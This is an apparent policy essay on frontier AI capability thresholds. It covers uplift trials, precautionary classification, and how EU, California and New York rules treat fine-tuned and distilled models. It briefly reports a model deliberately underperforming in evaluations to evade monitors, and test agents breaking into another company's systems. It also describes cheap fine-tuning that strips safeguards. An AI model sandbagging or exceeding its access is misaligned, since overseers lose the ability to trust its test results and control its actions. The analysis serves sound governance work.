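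The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The difference was clearest at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without AI, but even that fell just short of the usual standard for significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also seemed to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. The most likely explanation for these results is that AI helped modestly.

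*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found much more uplift on computer-based work. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Four of the sets also had results from experts using the internet, and the novices with language models beat the experts on three of them.

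The two results are compatible. A model can explain a procedure to someone who still contaminates the samples, and lack of practical skill may stop most novices. In that case, the Claude Opus 4 trial, which graded written plans, probably overstated how much more dangerous the model made a beginner. But the novices in the computer study often did worse than the models did alone, which suggests they weren't getting all the help the models could provide. As people become better at using models, the practical uplift could grow even if the models don't improve.

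Models have also improved a great deal. Hong and colleagues tested the models of mid-2025, and by the time they published their results in February 2026, the leading companies had already released newer ones. A careful laboratory trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, so a company would have to either decide without one or fall far behind its competitors by waiting for one before every release.

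Cyber thresholds depend less on trials with people. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention, so experts can test whether the model can exploit well-protected software. One clear success is stronger evidence than a small difference between two groups of novices, but it doesn't meet the threshold, which requires exploits in many systems.

### Precautionary classification

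Companies have mostly responded to uncertain results with precautionary classification, treating a model as over a threshold because tests can't show that it is under. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under this rule, an inconclusive trial counted against the model, as it did for Claude Opus 4.

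OpenAI did the same in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

The most detailed example is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased model. It had concluded this the night before from preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

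OpenAI kept testing Astra and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Besides the browser attacks, experts had seen Astra combine previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. The precautionary classification had lasted 25 days, and OpenAI released Astra two days later with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

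Google DeepMind takes precautions earlier, by setting "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the level and prepares a response. If the model still seems far from the level and its risks seem acceptable, Google DeepMind may adjust the alert threshold.

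One objection to precautionary classification is that the threshold is defined by what a model can do, but a precautionary label may only reflect how little the company knows. Two equally capable models could end up in different categories because one developer ran a larger trial. Newer models are also harder to clear than older ones, so once a company can't rule out the danger in one model, it will probably classify most later models the same way. Eventually nearly every leading model would be High, and outsiders couldn't use the label to tell which of them could help someone make a weapon.

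The reply is that waiting for proof costs more than adding safeguards without it. Suppose safeguards for Heron would cost its developer and users $10 million, and releasing it without them would cause $500 million in expected damage if it is dangerous. If the safeguards would prevent that damage, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that Heron is dangerous is above 2%. A trial whose results are consistent with anything from no uplift to more than fourfold uplift can't lower the estimated chance to 2%.

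Serious harm can also happen before a company has decided whether a model gives dangerous uplift. During a test on ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI cited the incident as one reason for strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training.

Test results that suggest a model is safe are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that when tests pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A low score from such a model would be weak evidence that it was safe. OpenAI's framework already calls for a conservative upper estimate of a model's ability if evaluators can't overcome this behaviour.

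The reply is convincing for safeguards such as filters and monitoring, which let most people keep using the model, though they have drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the models it monitored, and it warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. The case is weaker when the response is to stop development. If that cost $200 million in the Heron example, the chance of danger would have to be above 40% to justify stopping. Companies therefore have a reason to apply the label High readily and to be much more reluctant to use Critical.

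A company could fairly easily answer the objection about meaning by publishing whether it has shown that a model is over the threshold or has only failed to show that it is under. OpenAI did this for Astra, and Anthropic did it for Claude Opus 4. A company could also set a date for reviewing each precautionary decision, because a temporary measure can easily become permanent without one.

### Uplift compared with what?

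Uplift has to be measured against a baseline, and the companies have chosen baselines from the past. For biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI.

A company can instead compare a new model with the internet and the models people already have. Suppose that 10% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, 25% with existing models and 30% with the new model, Heron. Heron's uplift is threefold over the internet alone, which measures how much danger AI has added in total, but only 1.2-fold over existing models, which measures how much Heron's release would add.

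Comparing Heron with existing models seems fairer to its developer. If anyone can download a model that is nearly as dangerous, expensive safeguards on Heron may do little good. But small increases in uplift could add up over several releases without any one of them looking serious. If each new model gave 1.2 times the success rate of the one before, six releases would multiply the rate by 1.2^6, or about three. That is the same threefold uplift that looked alarming when Heron was compared with the internet.

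A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes harder to reproduce over time. Many search engines now answer questions with AI, so researchers who want a control group with only the internet have to block tools that people ordinarily use, and the group no longer reflects how people find information. A fixed baseline will also eventually put mediocre models over the threshold, as fixed compute thresholds do.

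The companies partly combine the two approaches. They use the old baseline to classify a model, then consider competing models when they choose safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may consider similar public models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a risk report if an argument about competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

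This order seems sensible, because the classification stays the same and outsiders can see that the company has made an allowance for competition. If existing models were part of the baseline, the same allowance could remove a model from the category without anyone noticing. Each company could still use the others' weaker safeguards to justify its own, which OpenAI's last condition is meant to prevent.

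The baseline also affects whether a trial can detect a difference. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 30%, researchers need about 60 people in each group, but for the difference between 25% and 30% they need about 1,250 in each. No published laboratory trial of AI uplift seems to have come close to that size. If a company compared Heron with existing models, almost any affordable trial would be inconclusive, and the classification would depend on how the company treated such a result.

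## When does a modified model count as a new model?

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. California adds the compute used in later training to the original total, but SB 53 is ambiguous about whether an outside company that fine-tunes a covered model becomes a frontier developer. Both rules measure compute, but a modification that uses little compute can sometimes change a model a great deal.

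### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes this idea from its guidance on ordinary products, which may count as new after an overhaul meant to change their performance, purpose or type. Because such a change is hard to measure in a model, the Commission uses a compute threshold as a proxy. The modification must have used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

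Heron was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it is 1.2 × 10^25. If a medical software company downloads Heron's weights and fine-tunes them with 10^23 operations, about 0.3% of the original compute, it does not become a provider. It would need to do 120 times as much training to reach the threshold.

The Commission chose a ratio because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. By the usual approximation, training P parameters on D tokens takes 6 × P × D operations, and a modification that trains the same parameters on d tokens takes 6 × P × d. The ratio is d/D, so the threshold is roughly a third of the original number of training tokens. For Heron that would be 5 trillion tokens, and the medical company used about 42 billion. The approximation works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model also uses compute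 to generate answers to learn from.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

The rule applies only to outsiders, because further development by the original provider is "never a new model", according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If a customer fine-tunes Heron through the developer's web service and never receives the weights, it can be unclear who counts as the modifier. The European Commission suggests that the answer may depend on who controls the weights, so the change might count as the developer's own.

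### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

For most models, these fallback figures are much stricter than the ordinary rule. If nobody outside Heron's developer could estimate its compute, a modifier would become a provider after using about 9% of the original compute instead of 33%. The difference is greater for a model just below the systemic-risk line. If the original compute was 9 × 10^24, the ordinary threshold would be 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fallback figure. A modifier therefore has good reason to look for the number of parameters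 and training tokens, which are enough to estimate the compute roughly.

The one-third rule also appears to leave a gap around the 10^25 threshold. Suppose an outside company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a new model starts from, so the modified model's total is 1.15 × 10^25, above the threshold. But the modification took only 28% of the original compute, so under the one-third rule the company is not a provider, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold. It appears that nobody owes the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations to train. The Commission could reply that the one-third figure is only indicative and that a significant change in capability is enough to make the company a provider,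 but a company could hardly have predicted that answer from the figure.

Merged models are also hard to classify. A developer can sometimes combine the skills of several fine-tuned copies of a model by averaging their weights, with almost no further training. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the combined weights toward the 10^25 threshold, but the merging itself would use far less than a third of the original model's training compute.

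### What the modifier owes

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its modification. Its copyright policy and its summary of training content cover only the data it added. The European Commission says in its FAQ that this limit lets developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

The guidelines make an exception when the original is a systemic-risk model. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full safety duties. A company that used 1.3 × 10^25 operations to modify Heron would have to assess the risks of the whole resulting model. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

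That argument implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. This is hard to do for an open-weight model, which thousands of people may fine-tune for purposes the provider never hears about.

### Cumulative counting in California

*California SB 53* (2025) counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any "other material modifications" toward a model's total. If a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, about 2% of the original compute, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

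This can put one version of a model inside the definition and leave another outside. If the developer made a second version from the original weights with only 5 × 10^23 operations of further training, its total would be 9.95 × 10^25 operations, and it would stay outside the definition. The EU would treat both versions as one model.

### Does an outside company become a frontier developer?

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a retailer with $3 billion in revenue fine-tunes it with another 10^23 operations. The retailer's version is a frontier model because its total is above 10^26. But most duties under SB 53 fall on frontier developers, so those duties apply to the retailer only if it counts as a frontier developer.

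SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition of a frontier model. On a narrow reading, a company that modifies a model is a frontier developer only if its own compute exceeds 10^26 operations. *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, takes this view and concludes that companies that customise someone else's model have no duties under the bill.

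On a broad reading, the specifications include the rule that the original run counts, so the retailer inherits the 2 × 10^26 operations. A reader raised this reading as an objection in a comment on *More on SB 53*. The phrase "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" also supports it, because it doesn't require the developer to have made the preceding model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute "seems to say yes" to counting the base model's compute. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, goes further and says the law reaches large companies that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model, though the definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention deployment.

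The narrow reading seems better. If the original run counted as the retailer's own compute, the words about what the person has used would add nothing, because every frontier model has a total above 10^26 by definition. The phrase about a preceding model would still serve a purpose under the narrow reading, because it covers a developer that keeps training its own earlier model. The legislative history also gives some support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, describes the main targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". A retailer that fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't fit that description. A court could still decide otherwise, and the same uncertainty applies in New York and Illinois because they use the same basic definition.

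Each reading has an unattractive result. Curl points out that under the broad reading, Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. This would depend on whether the Qwen model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Alibaba had not disclosed its compute. Under the narrow reading, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build AI products for programmers and lawyers, could start from open weights and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight.

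As a compromise, Curl proposes counting the cumulative compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exempt Airbnb and the retailer, although someone would have to define "substantial". Curl expects the Department of Technology to make the change, but the department can only advise the legislature.

*More on SB 53* also raises the concern that the original developer may have to publish a new transparency report whenever someone else substantially modifies its model. The enacted text makes this unlikely, because the duty applies when a frontier developer deploys a substantially modified version, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. The original developer doesn't deploy a version that the retailer made and offers to its own customers. So on the narrow reading, nobody has to publish a report about the retailer's version.

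### California's abandoned fine-tuning line

California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have made another company that fine-tuned a covered model the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning below that threshold would generally have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of mass casualties or similar harm.

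The second category seems to have contained a drafting mistake. Under its literal wording, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $500 to remove its safeguards might therefore have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative, though legislators probably worried most about this kind of modification.

According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the bill, an earlier draft set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute. Developers who allowed fine-tuning would have had to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed it. This would have solved the problem of modifiers not knowing the original compute, which the European rule handles with fallback figures. The final bill's fixed threshold made the disclosure unnecessary, but it did not scale with the original model's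 compute. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the European third, but only 6% for one trained with 5 × 10^26.

The table shows whether an outside company would take on a developer's duties by fine-tuning a model originally trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It assumes that the three larger modifications cost more than $10 million and that the company meets any revenue threshold.

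| Compute used by the outside company | EU guidelines | SB 53, narrow reading | SB 53, broad reading | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Lighter duties for smaller siblings

Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, and the smaller ones may exceed a compute threshold without adding much risk. Suppose Heron's developer trains Heron Mini in a separate run with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Heron Mini is a new model, and the EU presumes it belongs in the systemic-risk class, even if it does worse than Heron at everything.

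The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice for meeting the AI Act's duties, reduces some of the work for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer has to compare the new model with a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the Commission's AI Office has received the report.
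- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all quick benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk. The developer must not know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk. It may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk, but must leave a margin of safety for errors in the tests.

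A developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. If Heron Mini's developer had trained it heavily on programming, the model could be similarly safe for biological weapons but need the full process for cyberattacks. For each risk where the model meets the conditions, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations or give outside researchers free access for monitoring after release. If Heron Mini qualifies for every risk, its developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the code requires for a company's most capable models. The developer still has to send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison before release.

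The reference model can belong to another company, but the developer must have its weights and all other information needed to assess it fully. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Requiring every score to be equal or lower can disqualify a model by chance, even if it is no more capable than its reference. Suppose Heron Mini is exactly as capable as its reference, and its developer runs ten independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing an increase beyond the allowed margin. The chance of at least one false increase is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The chapter gives no number for a negligible margin, so developers have to choose one. A wide margin would help equally safe models qualify, but would also admit some slightly more dangerous ones.

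A more serious weakness is that the first condition lets a model released before July 2025 serve as a reference even if it never had a full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. This probably matters less each year, because a new model benefits from the comparison only if it scores no higher than the old one.

### When an updated model needs new tests

A developer may have to reassess a model that the law doesn't treat as new. Under the European Commission's code, a company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. Further training, access to new tools or more computation when answering can give it such grounds if they materially change what the model can do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.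 The requirement therefore covers updates that involve no training, which a rule based on training compute would not cover.

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but each large frontier developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

AI companies have used several kinds of trigger for reassessing a modified model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that unexpectedly increase capabilities, and changes that make the existing safety reports inapplicable, such as releasing the weights. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment when a model's effective compute, which also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework,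 from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies.

A time-based trigger catches a series of small updates that would not individually prompt new tests. OpenAI's trigger depends more directly on capability, but the company cannot detect an unexpected increase without testing. It therefore needs to run quick tests on every update and reserve the full assessment for surprising results.

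### Does little compute mean little change?

DeepSeek's R1 is a strong counterexample to the one-third rule's assumption that a modification using little compute usually leaves a model much the same. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming, but DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000 in computing, roughly 5% of the cost of V3's main training. An outside company making the same modification would have stayed far below the one-third threshold.

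Changing a model's behaviour can take even less training than changing its capabilities. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that training on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to undermine the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The ten examples added little to the model's capabilities but made it more likely to use them for harmful requests. Modifying an open-weight model could greatly change its risk while using a negligible share of the original training compute.

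Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI examined how dangerous a determined person could make them through modification. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to maximize its dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned model with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had rated below its High threshold in both areas.

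The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 in both areas. In biology, it slightly outperformed existing open-weight models on some tests but did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This assessment is more informative than a compute ratio because it measures the harm a modifier might add, and does so while the developer can still withhold the weights. It also gives the original developer a practical way to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which the European rule seems to call for. But a developer that wants to release a model benefits from a reassuring result, and someone else may later find a better training method. OpenAI's finding is good evidence that fine-tuning could not easily push gpt-oss over the High threshold in 2025, but much weaker evidence about a newer model that starts closer to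 the threshold.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has proposed judging modified models by how much their behaviour has changed. An evaluator would compare the modified model with the original instead of adding up the compute used to modify it.

Average scores would not be enough for such a comparison. Suppose Heron and a modified version each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. They might succeed on the same 700, or the modified version might have gained 150 correct answers and lost 150 others. In the second case, the two models behave differently on at least 300 questions despite having the same average. The evaluator would also have to run Heron twice and compare the two sets of answers, because a model's answers vary between runs.

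A behavioural test could detect the removal of safeguards with little compute, or a change like that from V3 to R1, if its questions covered the relevant behaviour. It would work even if the compute used to train the original model was secret, though the evaluator would need access to both models. The European Commission's code already includes a limited version of this test, which compares a sibling model's benchmark scores with those of a reference model.

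The main difficulty is that the size of a change may not match its danger. If the medical company trained Heron to answer only in Danish, nearly every answer would change. A version that differed only in its willingness to help with weapons might give almost identical answers to an ordinary set of questions. A regulator would have to give more weight to dangerous changes, which would make the test close to an ordinary risk assessment. A modifier also couldn't be sure of the result until it finished training, whereas it can calculate a third of 3.6 × 10^25 before it starts.

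The two approaches could be combined. A modifier below the one-third threshold could run a short behavioural comparison focused on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and become responsible for the new model only if the comparison showed a material increase in risk. This would add little work for most companies that fine-tune models, but it would not address someone who removes a model's safeguards anonymously and never reports it.

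## Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's category?

Under current laws, a distilled model doesn't seem to inherit its teacher's category. It belongs to a regulated category only if it qualifies on its own, usually through its training compute, which may be a small fraction of the teacher's. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have covered some distilled models, but the governor had that clause removed before it took effect.

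### How a student learns from a teacher

Unlike a fine-tuned model, a distilled student can share no weights with its teacher and can have a different size and design.

A developer with full access to the teacher can use its probabilities. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this sum over all tokens x:

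Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree.

Outsiders usually get only text from a commercial model. They send it many prompts, keep the good answers and train the student model to predict those answers token by token. The student often starts as an existing small model, so its starting weights and its new training data come from different models.

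Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model called Wren on 30 trillion tokens, using 5.4 × 10^24 operations. The company then buys 5 billion tokens of Heron's answers and trains Wren on them, which takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^9) = 9 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/40,000 of the compute used to train Heron. The European one-third rule doesn't make the company Heron's provider, because the company has modified only its own model.

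### New York's clause

In March 2025, the first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model above those thresholds. The version that passed in June added a condition that the distilled model's own compute cost exceed $5 million.

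The New York State Senate text defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded a student model larger than its teacher, though outsiders often can't compare sizes because companies keep them secret. It also excluded models distilled from the student, because a teacher had to meet the 10^26 test itself. The word "supervised" might also have excluded models trained by reinforcement learning in which the teacher graded their answers.

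Assembly Member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek. Bores didn't want the law to cover only the first companies to reach a capability while others, especially overseas, introduced similar risks by copying them. But Bores accepted that the clause would have missed DeepSeek's first well-known models, because the OpenAI model Bores believed they were distilled from was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

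The duties also applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, which would probably have kept DeepSeek out for longer. Bores gave the example of a company that made 20 distilled models at $5 million each. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on V3, so at that price it would have had to train about 17 qualifying distilled models before the law applied to it.

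The $5 million floor was also ambiguous, because it applied to the cost of a model's "final training run", which could mean only the distillation or all of the model's training. Suppose that Wren's teacher was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that a chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second costs $2 an hour. Wren's training on the teacher's answers would then cost about $1,250, and its original training about $7.5 million, so Wren would be above the floor only if all of its training counted. Bores described the $5 million as money spent on the distillation process, a reading that would have excluded most students that began as existing small models.

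The clause would have affected few companies at first. thezvi's *RTFB*, a supporter's reading of the bill, cites an estimate by OpenAI's o3-pro that probably no model met the clause in mid-2025, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Its guess for 2029 was about six American companies distilling at this scale, plus about six training the largest models. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but the low number is plausible given the two cost conditions.

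### Why New York dropped it

The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, wrote to legislators two days before the bill passed. It argued that start-ups would lose access to open models if leading developers held back releases because of duties on "AI derived from frontier models". On a later campaign page, *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses away*, it objected that an open-source developer would have to foresee the risks of any smaller model that others distilled from its own.

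This objection had some basis. Large developers had to describe in their safety protocols how they tested whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. But the campaign page also stated that the Act would regulate developers who spent more than $5 million on a distilled model, leaving out the $100 million condition.

The AI Alliance also complained that the bill ignored what models could do. The distillation clause was the one part of the definition that did depend on capability, because it covered a student model only if the student was about as capable as its teacher.

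Lapowsky (2025) reported in Transformer that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's wording. One of Lapowsky's sources said of the missing clause, "They just let China off the hook." According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to most of these changes, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

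Hochul gave general reasons in public and seems to have said nothing publicly about distillation in particular. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her objection, in the approval message, that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the change because companies would face fewer differences between states. The distillation clause probably disappeared because California's law had nothing like it.

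Even if the clause had survived, the new revenue test would have weakened it. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that the old test, based on compute spending, would have covered Chinese companies that generally have lower revenue.

The amendments also removed two indirect protections. The New York State Senate's replacement text no longer requires developers to test whether others could use their model to create another dangerous one. In the June version, developers also had to report unauthorised use of a frontier model if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A large distillation campaign might have met that description, but the amended law's list of incidents has no close equivalent. The amended law's cybersecurity requirement concerns unreleased weights, whereas distillation uses a model's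 outputs.

### What the remaining laws count

The American state laws add up the compute used to train a model's own weights. Wren's total therefore includes its original training and its later training on Heron's answers, but not Heron's own training.

The EU counts slightly more compute, because the European Commission's guidelines require a developer to include what it uses to generate private training data. It is less clear whether the developer must also include the compute when another company's model generates the data. That compute contributes to the student's abilities in the same way, which is a reason to include it. But Wren's developer doesn't know how many parameters Heron has, so it could only estimate the compute roughly.

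This uncertainty hardly matters in practice, because generating text takes little compute. Heron uses about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so 5 billion tokens take 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^21 operations.

| What the total includes | Wren's total |
|---|---|
| Wren's own training | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Also the generation of Heron's answers | 5.4 × 10^24 (the answers add less than 0.1%) |
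| Also Heron's training | 4.1 × 10^25 |

Wren would pass 10^25 under the second rule only if it were trained on about 4.7 trillion tokens of Heron's answers, more than 900 times as many as its developer bought. Only the third rule changes Wren's category. The guidelines count the compute used to produce the weights that a new model starts from. Wren doesn't start from Heron's weights, so the European total apparently doesn't include Heron's training either.

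A rule that added the teacher's training to the student's total would affect too many models. If 1,000 companies each trained a model on a few answers bought from Heron, every model's total would rise by 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The web also contains a lot of AI-written text, so almost any new model has learned something from a leading one. The rule could apply only when the teacher's answers exceed a minimum share of the student's training data, but Heron's answers make up less than 0.02% of Wren's tokens and might still account for much of Wren's skill.

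*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes another gap. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student below the threshold. In California, the unreleased teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, and a large company would still have to report on the risks of using the teacher internally. But the company wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the student, the only model the public could use.

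The Commission could still designate a strong student, but the American states have no such power.

### What passes from teacher to student

DeepSeek provided the best-known public evidence in January 2025, when it released six models distilled from its reasoning model R1. It made them by fine-tuning existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers DeepSeek reported on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

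| Model | Parameters | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

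The 32-billion-parameter student reached about 90% of R1's score in each subject with less than a twentieth of its parameters. The smallest student did much worse, especially in science, where guessing among four options would score 25%. But it beat GPT-4o in mathematics, by 28.9% to 9.3%. A student can therefore be far ahead of older flagship models in one subject and behind them in another.

The students' scores also partly reflect what the Qwen and Llama models could already do before distillation. To test how much the teacher mattered, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0% in mathematics, while the distilled one scored 72.6%. At that size, learning from R1 worked much better than DeepSeek's attempt to train the skill without a teacher.

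A student model does not always gain its teacher's abilities. In an earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these students did about as well as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had copied its confident style and gained little factual knowledge. They improved mainly on tasks that the training examples covered well. R1's students learned from long worked solutions to problems with checkable answers, which may be why they gained so much more of their teacher's ability.

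Safeguards carry over less reliably. A hosted model's filters are separate software, so the student doesn't get them. The student learns refusals only if its developer includes them in the training data, and a developer that wants useful answers will probably discard them. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model distilled from R1 behaved less safely than the Llama model it started from, because distillation had weakened its existing safety training.

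The teacher's refusals may also limit what the student learns. If Heron won't explain how to make a pathogen, its answers can't teach Wren much about it directly. Wren could match Heron in mathematics and still give a novice less help making a biological weapon. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because ordinary programming lessons teach many of the same skills.

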